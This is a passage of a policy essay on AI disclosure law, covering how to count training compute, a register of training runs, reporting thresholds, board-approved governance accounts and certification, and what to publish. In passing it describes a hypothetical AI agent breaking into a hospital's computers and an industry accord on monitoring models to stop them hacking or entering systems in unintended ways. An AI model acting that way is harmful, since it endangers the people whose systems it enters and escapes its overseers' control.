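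**Abandoned runs and experiments.** The Forum argues that a discarded version contributes nothing directly to the final model. Erben and colleagues agree, and compare the lessons from failed experiments to those a developer takes from earlier research. Leaving out discarded runs is a reasonable way to estimate capability, but it would let a company train four versions of a model, release the best, and report a quarter of the compute. Casper, Bailey and Schreier consider such selection part of developing the model.

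They acknowledge that their rule is hard to apply to basic research. Such research may help several models at once, and nobody can say exactly how much of it belongs to each. A disclosure duty on companies can avoid most of this problem by requiring one total for the year's experiments across all models. Sevilla, Ho and Besiroglu ask mainly for the compute of the final run, but consider it more rigorous to include earlier experiments.

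A failed run should still count in determining who must report, as it already does in California. A company that plans a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and stops halfway has shown that it can operate at that scale.

**Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.** Companies once used very little compute after pretraining. Erben and colleagues estimate that one kind of fine-tuning for Llama 3.1-405B took about 1 percent as much compute as its pretraining. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, training after pretraining took about 20 percent of the total. A rule that counted only pretraining would miss a growing share of training compute.

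Reinforcement learning also involves a lot of computing that doesn't directly adjust the model. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the game of Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to choose each move during training but only about 10¹¹ FLOP to learn from it. Counting only the learning step would leave out more than 99 percent of the computing. Erben and colleagues would count all of it, because the games were useful mainly for training that particular program. The same reasoning applies to a language model's attempts at a task during reinforcement learning.

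**Synthetic data.** If a company generates 100 synthetic samples and trains on the best ten, the Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100. Erben and colleagues would leave synthetic data generation out of the count. They argue that a company can reuse the data for many models, and that outsiders can't easily tell which model generated it. One dataset they mention drew on 17 models, many of them closed, with undisclosed compute. But they accept that the AI Act's recitals list synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

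The Commission's approach seems better for data that a company generates itself, because the company has the records. For data it buys, the company could estimate the compute from the price. But the exemption for public data creates a loophole. The invented company could publish its synthetic data and bring its total back down to 9.2 × 10²⁵, although its competitors would then get the data for free.

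In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Casper, Bailey and Schreier give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million, excluding the cost of training its teacher, DeepSeek-R1. The Commission also leaves out the teacher's training, which makes sense if a teacher has many students, because otherwise all of the teacher's compute would be added to each student's total. But a company could then train a very large teacher, keep it for internal use, and release only students below the threshold. To prevent this, the law should count the teacher as a separate model and require the company to name it in the student's entry.

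**Number precision.** Chips can store numbers in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and each halving roughly doubles their speed. The Forum, the Commission, and Erben and colleagues all count operations the same way at every precision. Erben and colleagues justify this by noting that a model trained at 32 bits performs only marginally better than one trained at 16 bits with the same number of operations. The company must use the chip's peak speed for the format it used. An H100 performs close to 10¹⁵ operations a second in a 16-bit format and about twice that in 8 bits, so using the speed for the wrong format could double or halve the result.

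**Joint and acquired models.** Suppose one company trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a second company buys it and adds 5 × 10²⁵. The model's total is then above 10²⁶, although neither company has used that much itself. The simplest rule is to count all the compute used to train the model, whichever company used it, as the Commission requires when a developer starts from an existing model. Casper, Bailey and Schreier would also treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer, so that they couldn't stay under the threshold by splitting a training run.

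They would exempt open models that a developer gets free from others, because anyone can use them and their compute is often unknown. To stop a company from publishing a half-finished model and then restarting its compute count from zero, they suggest counting the compute of any model it released itself in the previous six months or so. Under a further Commission test, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. By that test, a company could add 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to a 3 × 10²⁶ model without becoming a provider, which would leave a lot of compute out of a disclosure regime.

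Training compute is harder to count when a developer combines several models. If one model is built from ten that each took 10²⁵ FLOP, the total could be 10²⁶ if all ten count, or 10²⁵ if only the largest does. Erben and colleagues prefer the lower figure for some of these combinations, but admit that it could help companies hide compute. For a disclosure duty, the full sum is safer, with the compute for any shared ancestor model counted only once.

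**Safety work.** Casper, Bailey and Schreier would exempt work that only reduces risk, so that companies can't lower their compute count by cutting it. This makes sense for testing, which doesn't change the model, but is less convincing for safety training. Erben and colleagues warn that safety techniques can also improve capabilities, and that regulators would struggle to separate the two. Companies could include safety training in the total and list it separately.

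Finally, the rule needs a limit on what companies may ignore. Erben and colleagues would let companies skip detailed tracking of activities that together use less than 20 percent of total compute, unless the regulator asks for it. Synthetic data makes up only 14 percent of the hypothetical company's total, so this allowance could exempt the item that puts the company over the threshold. The Forum's 5 percent limit is better for companies near the threshold.

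### A register of training runs

Even with a good counting rule, one annual total gives readers little information. Suppose the invented company also started a larger model, stopped partway through, and ran many small experiments. Its year might look like this:

| Entry | FLOP | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Run A, pretraining | 7.2 × 10²⁵ | Completed |
| Synthetic data for run A | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Used in training |
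| Run B, reinforcement learning on A | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | Completed and released |
| Run C, a larger model | 6.0 × 10²⁵ | Abandoned |
| Experiments, combined | 8.0 × 10²⁵ | – |
| **Total for the year** | **2.47 × 10²⁶** | |

A reader who saw only the total might assume the company had trained a single model more than twice as large as the real one. The register also includes run C, which would not appear in a report on released models. The company could then explain in its governance account why it abandoned that run. A run that lasts from November to February is one entry in the register, whereas annual totals would split it between two years.

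Erben and colleagues list the records that a regulator would need to check a compute total, including the chips, the utilisation, the duration and the method of calculation. A register needs those and a few more:

| Field | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| Run identifier, developer and any partners | Stops partners from each reporting half a run, or both reporting all of it |
| Starting model, teacher models and their totals | Shows compute that came from earlier runs or acquisitions |
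| Start and end dates, with pauses | Lets readers compare the run with the available chips |
| Planned total and final total | Reveals runs that grew or stopped early |
| Breakdown into pretraining, later training and synthetic data | Lets readers apply a different counting rule |
| Number and type of chips, chip-hours, number format and utilisation | Provides the hardware calculation |
| Active parameters and training tokens | Provides the calculation from the model's design |
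| Repeated operations and other exclusions | Explains gaps between the two calculations |
| Margin of error and its causes | Shows how much weight the figure can bear |
| Outcome: released, internal use, still running or abandoned | Connects the run to a decision in the governance account |

Some of these fields, particularly parameters and tokens, are commercially sensitive, and a company could give them to the regulator without publishing them.

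The company should open each entry before training begins. This is feasible because the EU guidelines already tell providers to estimate total training compute before pretraining starts, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models*. Erben and colleagues think a developer has a high-confidence estimate once it commits chips to the run, a few days to two weeks before the start. If the company records its plan at that point, it can't later describe a failed frontier run as a small experiment.

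The register also needs a minimum run size, or it would fill up with thousands of tiny experiments. A tenth of the reporting threshold might work, with all smaller runs combined in one line. To stop companies from splitting a large run into pieces below the minimum, the test should count all the compute used to train the model, including the compute used to produce its starting weights.

Continuous training is a bigger problem. Erben and colleagues expect that some developers may update a model indefinitely. The company could close an entry whenever it releases a new version, or at the end of the reporting year if it releases none, and carry the cumulative total forward. These cutoffs would be a little arbitrary, like the end of a financial year.

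The Forum's suggestion that companies report only the best variant every six months would defeat much of the purpose of disclosure. It is a reasonable way to limit expensive safety testing, but adding a line to a register takes very little work. A weaker variant may also be the one the company uses most widely, and the Forum itself recognises wide use as a reason for further reporting.

### What a fixed threshold misses

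A threshold is a crude tool because, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes, most risks increase gradually while a threshold divides companies into two groups. A fixed compute threshold also goes out of date, and there are good arguments both for raising it and for lowering it.

Larger training runs are an argument for raising the threshold. Frontier training compute has grown by a factor of 350 million in 13 years, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). If the largest run has reached about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, as Epoch AI's growth rate would imply, a model at 10²⁶ took only a twenty-fifth as much. Erben and colleagues want thresholds to select the ten or twenty most advanced models, and they recommend raising the EU's figure to 10²⁶. Their projections for the number of models above 10²⁵ between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007,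 a range wide enough to make a regulator's workload hard to plan.

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, which is an argument for lowering the reporting threshold. A model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations today may be able to do things that once required a larger run. Legislators therefore have to decide whether the threshold should follow the frontier or a particular level of capability. There is less reason to raise the threshold for disclosure than for mandatory safety testing, because reading a statement takes a regulator far less work than evaluating a model.

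One alternative is a moving threshold, such as a tenth of the largest known training run. It would adjust automatically, but only if somebody knew the size of the largest run, and developers have mostly stopped publishing that figure. A register would supply it. Companies might still time their disclosures to influence the threshold, and smaller developers would find it harder to plan. A scheduled review of the threshold is less elegant but more practical.

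Developers have also shifted compute to later training and to inference, which means running a finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Small amounts of later training can have large effects. In one study that Erben and colleagues cite, a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 45 to 68 percent after extra training that used about 2 percent as much compute as its original training. A developer can also improve a model's answers without more training by letting it work longer on each problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews existing threshold regimes and finds that none attaches a duty to inference, though it still considers training compute useful for an initial selection of models.

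*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, some of which try to fill these gaps with separate limits on later training or on the speed of a computing cluster. Only four of the eight specify thresholds, and their upper limits on total training compute range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Because the proposals differ a thousandfold on the main figure, it would be unwise to write several new thresholds into a disclosure law. Companies could instead report their annual inference compute, which would not affect who is covered but would give regulators some data for setting a threshold later.

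### Spending and revenue

A spending threshold would depend less on technical definitions. Casper, Bailey and Schreier want separate tests for cost and compute, either of which would bring a company under the law. They argue that developers can trade one for the other. Text written by people is expensive but uses no compute, while synthetic data is cheap but uses a lot. A company could keep one total low by changing its mix of data, but would find it harder to keep both low.

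California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A model below either threshold would have been exempt. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate of about $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP. At that rate, a training run just over 10²⁶ FLOP would cost roughly $70 million and fall outside the bill despite meeting the compute test.

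Training cost is also hard to measure. Companies could disagree about whether to include salaries and failed experiments. The price of compute also falls by a factor of about 1.35 each year, so the same budget would buy about two and a half times as many operations after three years. Total annual spending on AI research and development would be a better test than the cost of one model, because it includes experiments and abandoned runs and doesn't require companies to assign costs to particular models. Auditors already examine the accounts it comes from, although companies would still need a common definition of AI research.

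Revenue is even easier to verify, and California already uses it to limit most duties to large companies. But revenue is a poor measure of how much a company trains. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors could train a frontier model before it sells anything, and a large software company could have huge revenue and train nothing. A revenue threshold makes sense for reducing smaller developers' paperwork, but it shouldn't exempt a company from disclosing a very large run.

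The strongest design is probably to require reporting from any company that passes a threshold for either compute or annual spending on AI research. The spending test would cover companies that interpret the counting rule too much in their own favor, and it would help outsiders see who must report. Even specialists currently make mistakes about this. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* says that no current model meets the 10²⁶ threshold and that the threshold is several orders of magnitude above the current generation, but Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used five times the threshold amount.

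### The margin of error

The Commission lets providers use any method that is accurate, in their best judgement, to within 30 percent of the reported estimate, and expects them to document their assumptions. For the invented company's 1.07 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the range is about 7.5 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁶. A company that publishes a figure should also give a range no wider than 30 percent either way and the counting rule it used.

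A margin of 30 percent is generous for a finished run. The Commission chose it partly because providers may have to estimate the total before training ends. Once a run is over, the company knows which chips it used and for how long, and even frequent hardware failures make little difference. Chips failed about every three hours during the training of Llama 3, which reduced utilisation by an estimated 1 percent. This small loss and the 6 percent gap between the simple and detailed counts for Llama 3.1 suggest that 10 percent is a realistic target for final figures. Companies could keep the wider margin for planned runs and for compute they bought from others.

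Companies shouldn't use the margin of error as an excuse for staying just below the threshold. With a 30 percent error, any reported total above about 7.7 × 10²⁵ could actually exceed 10²⁶. A company in that range could send its calculation to the regulator confidentially, even if it believes it has no duty to publish. The invented company would then have to explain why it left out the synthetic data.

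## Writing the governance account and getting board approval

The register lists what a company trained, and the governance account should record who decided whether each model went ahead and on what grounds.

Developers already publish a good deal about governance that nobody outside can test. Much of it is in the present tense: a committee meets, leaders review the risks, staff raise concerns. It is harder to be vague about a past year, because the committee either met in March or it didn't. An account that covered these seven items would give readers something to check:

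| Item | What the company would publish | How a reader could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-makers | Who can approve, delay or stop a training run or release, and who can overrule them | Ask current and former staff whether those people really decide |
| Thresholds | The test results, compute totals or events that force a decision | Compare with the register and published test results |
| Decisions in the year | Date, model, outcome and main reason for each | Compare with release dates and outside evaluators' records |
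| Exceptions | Each departure from the company's own procedure, and who allowed it | Compare with the procedure in the published framework |
| Internal audit | Number of findings, how serious they were, and how many are overdue | Compare with the findings still open a year earlier |
| Safety resources | Staff, spending and compute, under a stated definition | Compare with earlier years and earlier promises |
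| Changes | Every change to the people, thresholds or procedures, with a reason | Read two years' statements side by side |

The list of exceptions probably deserves the closest reading. A company under pressure to release a model will rarely abolish a safety procedure, but it may waive the procedure once for a good reason, and then again. If a developer releases a model every few months but reports no exceptions for three years, either its procedures are very loose or it isn't recording the exceptions.

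Internal audit staff check whether their colleagues follow company procedures, and report to the board rather than to the managers they check. A developer without an internal audit team should have to say so. Publishing every finding in full could help attackers, but publishing the number of overdue findings would reveal very little.

Safety budgets need a definition so that companies can't count work such as spam filtering, but they are still worth disclosing. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote, over four years, 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far to research on controlling highly capable AI. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team responsible never received that share. Because the promise ran for four years, outsiders could not have told whether OpenAI was breaking it or starting slowly. Publishing the amount planned and the amount used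 each year would have made this easier to judge.

### From a vague sentence to a testable one

Suppose the invented company from the previous section, which released run B and abandoned run C, drafts this sentence:

> Senior leadership reviews significant risks before major decisions and takes appropriate action.

"Senior leadership" could be anyone, so the company should start by identifying the people with the power to decide:

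> A release committee of five, chaired by the chief safety officer, reviews significant risks before major decisions and takes appropriate action.

The account would list the five names. But "significant" and "major" still let the company choose afterwards which cases counted. It should replace both words with a trigger:

> The release committee reviews every model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP before anyone outside the research team uses it.

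Now there is a rule, though a reader can't tell whether anyone followed it. "Appropriate action" therefore has to become a list of what the committee did:

> In 2027 the committee reviewed two models. On 4 June it approved run B for release, on condition that the outside evaluator reported first. On 9 September it stopped run C after the model exceeded the company's limit for cyberattack skills.

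Finally, the company adds the part it would most like to leave out:

> On 11 June the chief executive released run B, five days before the evaluator reported.

The evaluator knows when it delivered its report, and customers know when they got the model. If the register contained a third model above 10²⁵ FLOP, readers could ask why the committee never reviewed it. But only someone with access to internal records could tell whether the committee spent a month or ten minutes on run B, or whether the company really stopped run C because it had run out of money.

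### What board approval changes

By approving the statement, the board adopts it as the company's own. Directors need more than the text to do that responsibly, so management should also give them the compute calculations, the full log of decisions and exceptions, the internal audit report, any written disagreement from safety staff, and a list of what the company plans to withhold. The minutes should record which papers the directors received and when, how long they discussed them, what they asked, what they changed, and who voted against, so that a rushed review would be on the record.

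Board minutes can matter in court. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak. The minutes showed no regular board discussion of food safety, and the court thought this supported the claim that the directors had made no real effort to monitor the company's most important risk. Several big AI developers are Delaware companies, and their lawyers will know the case. It gives directors a reason to discuss safety regularly, although it may also encourage minutes that note a discussion took place without recording what anyone said.

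A board can approve a false account without knowing it, because directors know mostly what managers tell them. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers. OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that Altman returned four days later, after a staff revolt and pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him were on their way out. Helen Toner, one of those directors, said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. OpenAI disputes that safety concerns lay behind the firing, and an independent review attributed it to a breakdown in trust. But if Toner is right, the board could have approved a false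 governance account in 2023 without most of the signatories knowing it was false.

Directors' liability for false statements depends on where the company publishes the governance account. Under section 463 of the UK's Companies Act 2006, directors must compensate their company for losses from untrue statements in certain parts of its annual reporting, if they knew the statements were untrue or didn't care whether they were. They are liable only to the company, not to members of the public who believed the statements. The section doesn't cover a separate document on a website. An AI disclosure law would therefore need its own rule against false statements, and would have to specify whether directors who knowingly or recklessly approve such statements are personally liable.

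### Three ways to sign

Legislators could ask the whole board to approve the statement, ask a named officer to certify it, or require a certificate backed by tests of the company's internal controls. Each design has a precedent.

| | Whole board | Named officer: UK Senior Accounting Officer | Officers and tested controls: US Sarbanes-Oxley Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The signed document** | Board resolution, sometimes with one director's signature | Yearly certificate on the company's tax accounting arrangements | Certificate with each quarterly and annual report, plus a yearly report on controls |
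| **Who sees it** | The public sees the approved statement | The tax authority | The public |
| **Penalty** | Usually falls on the company | £5,000 on the officer for failing in the main duty, and £5,000 for a missing or careless certificate | Up to $5 million and 20 years in prison for a wilfully false certificate |

The UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015 requires large businesses to publish a yearly statement on forced labour in their supply chains, which the board must approve and a director must sign. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2021) reported in *Modern Slavery Act* that after five years, two in five companies were not complying and none had faced an injunction or a penalty. This suggests that a director's signature achieves little when nobody checks for it, though it isn't a clean test of board approval because the Act also lacks enforcement.

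Under the Finance Act 2009, a large company must name its senior accounting officer to HM Revenue and Customs, the UK tax authority. That officer must take reasonable steps to ensure the company has systems that can calculate its tax accurately, and must certify annually whether they were in place all year. If they weren't, the certificate must explain what was wrong.

The officer vouches for the systems, not for every tax figure. An AI law could similarly have a chief safety officer certify that no model reached customers without the committee's recorded approval, since a safety officer can't honestly certify that a model is safe.

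Researchers have published much less about these rules than about Sarbanes-Oxley, no doubt partly because the certificates are confidential. The penalty is tiny for a senior executive, so any effect probably comes from personal embarrassment and the leverage an officer gains by refusing to sign. In *Thathiah v HMRC* (2017), a tax tribunal upheld a finance director's appeal against penalties under the rules.

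**Officers and tested controls.** Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify that they have reviewed each report, that to their knowledge it contains no materially untrue or misleading statement, and that they have evaluated the company's controls. They must also certify that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses and any fraud involving management. Section 906 requires a related certificate and sets prison terms for officers who knowingly certify a false report.

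Section 404 requires management to assess the company's controls over financial reporting every year. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on them. A control might be a rule that two people must approve a payment, and testing it might mean checking a sample of payments for both approvals.

The evidence on the signature alone is mixed. In the summer of 2002, American regulators ordered the leaders of more than 900 large companies to certify their accounts under oath. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO certification of earnings numbers value-relevant?*, found no meaningful market reaction. Hirtle (2006), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Companies*, found that share prices rose when banks certified. Banks' accounts are unusually hard for outsiders to assess, and so are AI developers' safety procedures,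 so Hirtle's result is the more encouraging one here. But share prices reflect what investors believed, which may have been wrong. A severe penalty also does not guarantee a conviction. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive prosecuted over a false certificate, was acquitted in 2005, although five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud.

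Testing the controls seems to do more, but it also costs more. *The Effect of SOX Internal Control Deficiencies and Their Remediation on Accrual Quality* (Ashbaugh-Skaife, Collins and colleagues, 2008) found that companies with weak controls produced less reliable accounting estimates, and that the estimates improved once auditors confirmed the company had fixed the problem. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) compared small companies on either side of a size threshold. Those that had to comply reported earnings more cautiously, but the compliance costs reduced their market value. Such costs matter less for a disclosure duty on companies that spend billions of dollars on chips.

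*How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2012) has a more worrying result for AI. Among companies that later had to correct their accounts because of weak controls, only a minority had reported the weakness at the time. If companies often miss or conceal their own weaknesses despite outside auditors and the threat of prison, AI developers will too.

It would be best for the whole board to approve the text of the governance account, and for the chief executive and the head of safety to certify the facts in it. Staff who didn't run the safety procedures would test those facts first. They could check the deployment logs to see whether the committee approved every model launch, and then check whether the company met the conditions of every approval. The chief executive should certify the facts as well because a head of safety may lack the power to stop a release,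 as the invented case of run B illustrates.

### The argument over a named director

In 2015 HMRC, Britain's tax authority, consulted on making large businesses publish their tax strategies. It proposed that each business name someone at executive board level who was accountable for the document, but the government rejected that proposal.

Business disliked the idea, and "over three quarters" of respondents disagreed with it, according to Out-Law News' *UK government drops individual accountability from large business tax strategy plans*. Most wanted the whole executive board to be accountable, arguing that this was consistent with company law and that a tax strategy belonged to the company rather than to an individual. The government accepted their view. Heather Self, a tax expert at the law firm Pinsent Masons, called the revised plans "much more workable", but doubted that publication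 would change companies' attitudes much.

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), Britain's regulator for corporate governance and audit, raised the same legal objection. The FRC (2015) wrote to HMRC that a British board takes decisions collectively, and that executive directors, who run the company, share the same responsibility as non-executive directors, who oversee them. It argued that singling out one director would undermine that shared responsibility and was "unlikely to deliver the improved tax compliance you seek". It expected greater transparency and a code of practice to achieve more.

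If one director answers for the safety statement, the others may stop reading it. A company could also give the job to someone with little influence, who would take the blame for other people's decisions.

But the legal objection seems weaker than it sounds, because an officer can vouch for facts while the whole board remains responsible for the document. The Senior Accounting Officer rules had required personal certificates for six years by then without ending collective responsibility, and the FRC mentions those rules in its own letter as a model for deciding which companies the new duty should cover.

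The best case for individual accountability comes from banking. In *Changing Banking for Good* (2013), the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that top bankers had escaped responsibility for failures by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Since 2016, senior managers at British banks have each had a written statement of their responsibilities. In 2023 the Financial Conduct Authority decided to fine and ban Jes Staley, the former chief executive of Barclays, for approving a letter to the regulator that contained misleading statements about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein. A tribunal upheld the ban in 2025 but reduced the fine.

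AI developers look more like banks in this respect than like ordinary taxpayers. Their release decisions can harm people outside the company, and a few executives often make them quickly. Anthropic's proposal for a transparency law includes a responsible corporate officer, so at least one developer doesn't consider the idea unworkable.

The FRC also warned that a list of detailed requirements would not prevent boilerplate, and recommended clear principles "alongside some key content elements". The seven items above are such elements for the governance account, but they need a principle to go with them, for instance that the account must let an informed reader work out why the company released, delayed or stopped each model.

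### The boards that would have to sign

Board approval assumes a board that can refuse. AI developers have several unusual arrangements, and in some of them refusal would be difficult.

**Private companies.** Shareholders of a listed company at least see its governance reports. Moini points out that the public may not know about a private company's deals with major shareholders or what its directors earn, details that even a regional bank discloses. A private developer's governance account should therefore include basic facts that other companies publish elsewhere, such as who the directors are, who appointed them and which of them work for investors.

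In Britain, such a requirement would go against the direction of policy. The UK government's *Modernising Corporate Reporting to support long-term economic growth* (2026), a consultation that closed on 30 November 2026, asks whether private companies should have to report on governance at all, since their owners are often close to their managers. It proposes to reserve the annual report for what investors and creditors need, and describes a "Reporting Gateway" in Whitehall that will examine proposals for new duties. This reasoning makes sense for a family manufacturer, whose owners bear most of the consequences of poor governance, but it fits a frontier developer badly because the people most exposed to a dangerous model don't own shares. Supporters of the duty would do better to propose a separate document under an AI statute, much as the FRC advised for tax strategies.

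A founder who controls most of the shareholder votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta, can replace directors who refuse to approve his account of a decision. The board's approval is therefore weak evidence of independent scrutiny, though it still exposes directors to questions. The account should record any split board vote and any director's resignation over safety.

**Public-benefit companies.** Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* explains that such a company can formally balance shareholders' interests against wider ones. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint a majority of the board, but the founders keep 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. The trust's members include Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and, since October 2026, the physicist Christopher Stubbs.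 Stokel-Walker asks who gets to refuse when commercial interests and the company's mission conflict. A governance account could answer that by reporting when the trust gave advice on a risk decision and whether the company followed it.

Delaware already requires public benefit corporations to report to their shareholders on their public purpose at least every two years. The companies don't have to publish the report or have an outside party check it unless their own rules require it.

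Anthropic also became a listed company on 19 November 2026, which brings it under Sarbanes-Oxley. If it describes its safety procedures in an annual report to investors, its chief executive and finance chief must certify that, to their knowledge, the description isn't materially untrue, whereas the same description on its website needs no such certification. Section 404 wouldn't help much, because it covers financial controls and, under long-standing rules for newly listed companies, applies only from the second annual report.

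OpenAI's business is a public benefit corporation, but since a restructuring in October 2025 a non-profit foundation has appointed its directors. A safety committee of the foundation's board can hold back a release. The company's board and this committee should both sign the disclosure statement, because if the company's board alone approved it, the people with the strongest formal power over safety might not have to confirm any of it.

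Some frontier AI developers are units of larger groups. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, and SpaceX now owns xAI. A subsidiary's board may consist of employees who can't overrule head office, while the parent's directors also oversee other businesses, such as advertising or rockets. The parent's board should approve the statement because it controls the budget, and the head of the AI unit should certify the facts. The UK consultation proposes to move governance reporting from individual companies to whole groups. For AI, the law would have to ensure that group reports still cover the unit's safety decisions in detail.

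### The White House accord

The accord that six developers and President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 would supply some of the machinery that a truthful governance account needs. It is one page long and describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and prevents them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
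2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company deals with what they contain.

This resembles section 404 of Sarbanes-Oxley without the signed certificate or the penalties. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but according to the National Law Review, no federal agency supervises it and no government body certifies that a company has complied. The text, most of which appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, says only that "it may make sense" to turn the steps into law as the technology develops.

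Much depends on the word "independent", which the accord doesn't define. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could both keep the commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Her company sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter standards, but the accord does leave this gap. The same problem affects the board committee, since a director who doesn't work at a founder-controlled company could still owe the seat to the founder.

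The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) points out that this could raise antitrust concerns, and that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development. Companies would face less antitrust risk if a legislature or regulator set the standards. The FRONTIER Act, now before Congress, contains many of the accord's principles, including independent evaluation.

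On 3 December, officials and the companies met and agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

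The January dates leave committees little to review. A committee that meets on the deadline could be looking at standards the company adopted the same day, with an auditor it hired a month earlier. The committee can still use its first meeting to decide what reports it wants and how often. But the companies have agreed to announce only a process, not what their auditors or committees find. In February, outsiders will know whether a committee has met only if the company or the White House says so.

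## Choosing what is published and what goes only to the regulator

In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to be transparent with the public about how they manage risk, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They would still share the withheld details with trusted bodies such as their home governments. Belfield applies this proportionality test to each kind of information separately. The commitments leave each company to weigh its own secrets against everyone else's interest in them, whereas a disclosure law would have to set that balance itself.

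### What each item would reveal

Customers, investors and researchers can use a compute total to judge roughly how big a company's effort was and to get some idea of its energy use and emissions. Rivals can also use it to estimate the company's costs, but that does little harm once the model is on sale.

Training and release dates are most useful to everybody, including rivals, before training starts. Belfield points out that schools, job centres and retraining providers could prepare for a release, and that government evaluators could keep staff free for testing. But a rival that knows a run will finish in May can move its own launch up to April. After release, the dates are of little use to rivals, but readers can still use them to check the company's account.

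Chip counts and site addresses help a regulator far more than they help the public. People who live near a data centre have a fair interest in its power and water use, but they don't need to know which model it is training. Belfield expects locations to become hard to hide anyway. He argues that a one-gigawatt cluster makes economic sense only for frontier training, and that satellite images show gas turbines and power lines. The economic argument may be out of date, since developers now also need enormous capacity to serve customers.

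Planned training runs are the most sensitive item. If the list were public, rivals would learn a company's strategy for the coming months, and thieves would learn when a valuable new model will exist. The government needs the list for early warning, but the public can get much of the benefit later if the company publishes the planned compute total beside the final one.

Publishing governance decisions does a company little harm by comparison. A rival gains almost nothing from learning that a committee of five met on 4 June, while readers get an account they can test. Two parts need care: the reason for stopping a model, which might describe a dangerous ability in enough detail to help someone reproduce it, and any decision about an unreleased model, which reveals that the model exists. For security measures, Belfield suggests stating publicly that protection is sufficient and giving the details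 to governments.

It is harder to decide what to publish about incidents. If an AI agent has broken into a hospital's computers, the hospital needs to know at once, and so may other hospitals. Publishing how the agent got in would help attackers until somebody fixes the weakness. Security researchers often tell the software's maker first and publish after a repair or a fixed period, commonly 90 days. The same approach would work for most AI incidents.

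### The argument for secrecy

Figures that look harmless separately can reveal a secret when published together. The invented company's run A used 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2,000 hours, so a rival can work out that it averaged 10¹⁹ operations a second. If each chip has a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second and utilisation was between 20 and 60 percent, the company had between 17,000 and 50,000 chips, a range too wide to tell the rival much. If the company also publishes its chip count of 25,000, the rival can calculate that utilisation was 40 percent. A competitor at 30 percent then knows that its own chips could do a third more work.

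Publishing the number of training tokens as well would be worse. Dividing 7.2 × 10²⁵ training operations by six and by 3 × 10¹³ tokens gives 4 × 10¹¹ active parameters, from which rivals could estimate what the model costs to run and how far they could undercut its price. Legislators therefore have to consider combinations of figures as well as each figure separately.

The security argument has the same structure. A foreign intelligence service would learn most from a document that showed which training run took place at which site and when. It would also get a yearly survey of another country's AI capacity without having to gather the information itself, while developers in its own country might publish nothing.

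Published totals might also encourage a race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams competing to build a powerful AI first, where each can go faster by skimping on safety. In the model, danger increases as the teams learn more about one another's capabilities, because a leading team that knows a rival is close has a reason to cut corners.

Secrecy can drive a race too. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, which strengthened demands to build more American ones. Satellite photographs later showed that the Soviets had only a handful. The model is also about knowing a rival's capability, and a compute total for last year's run is weak evidence of that. The racing argument seems persuasive for planned runs but much less so for old ones.

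### Ways to publish less without publishing nothing

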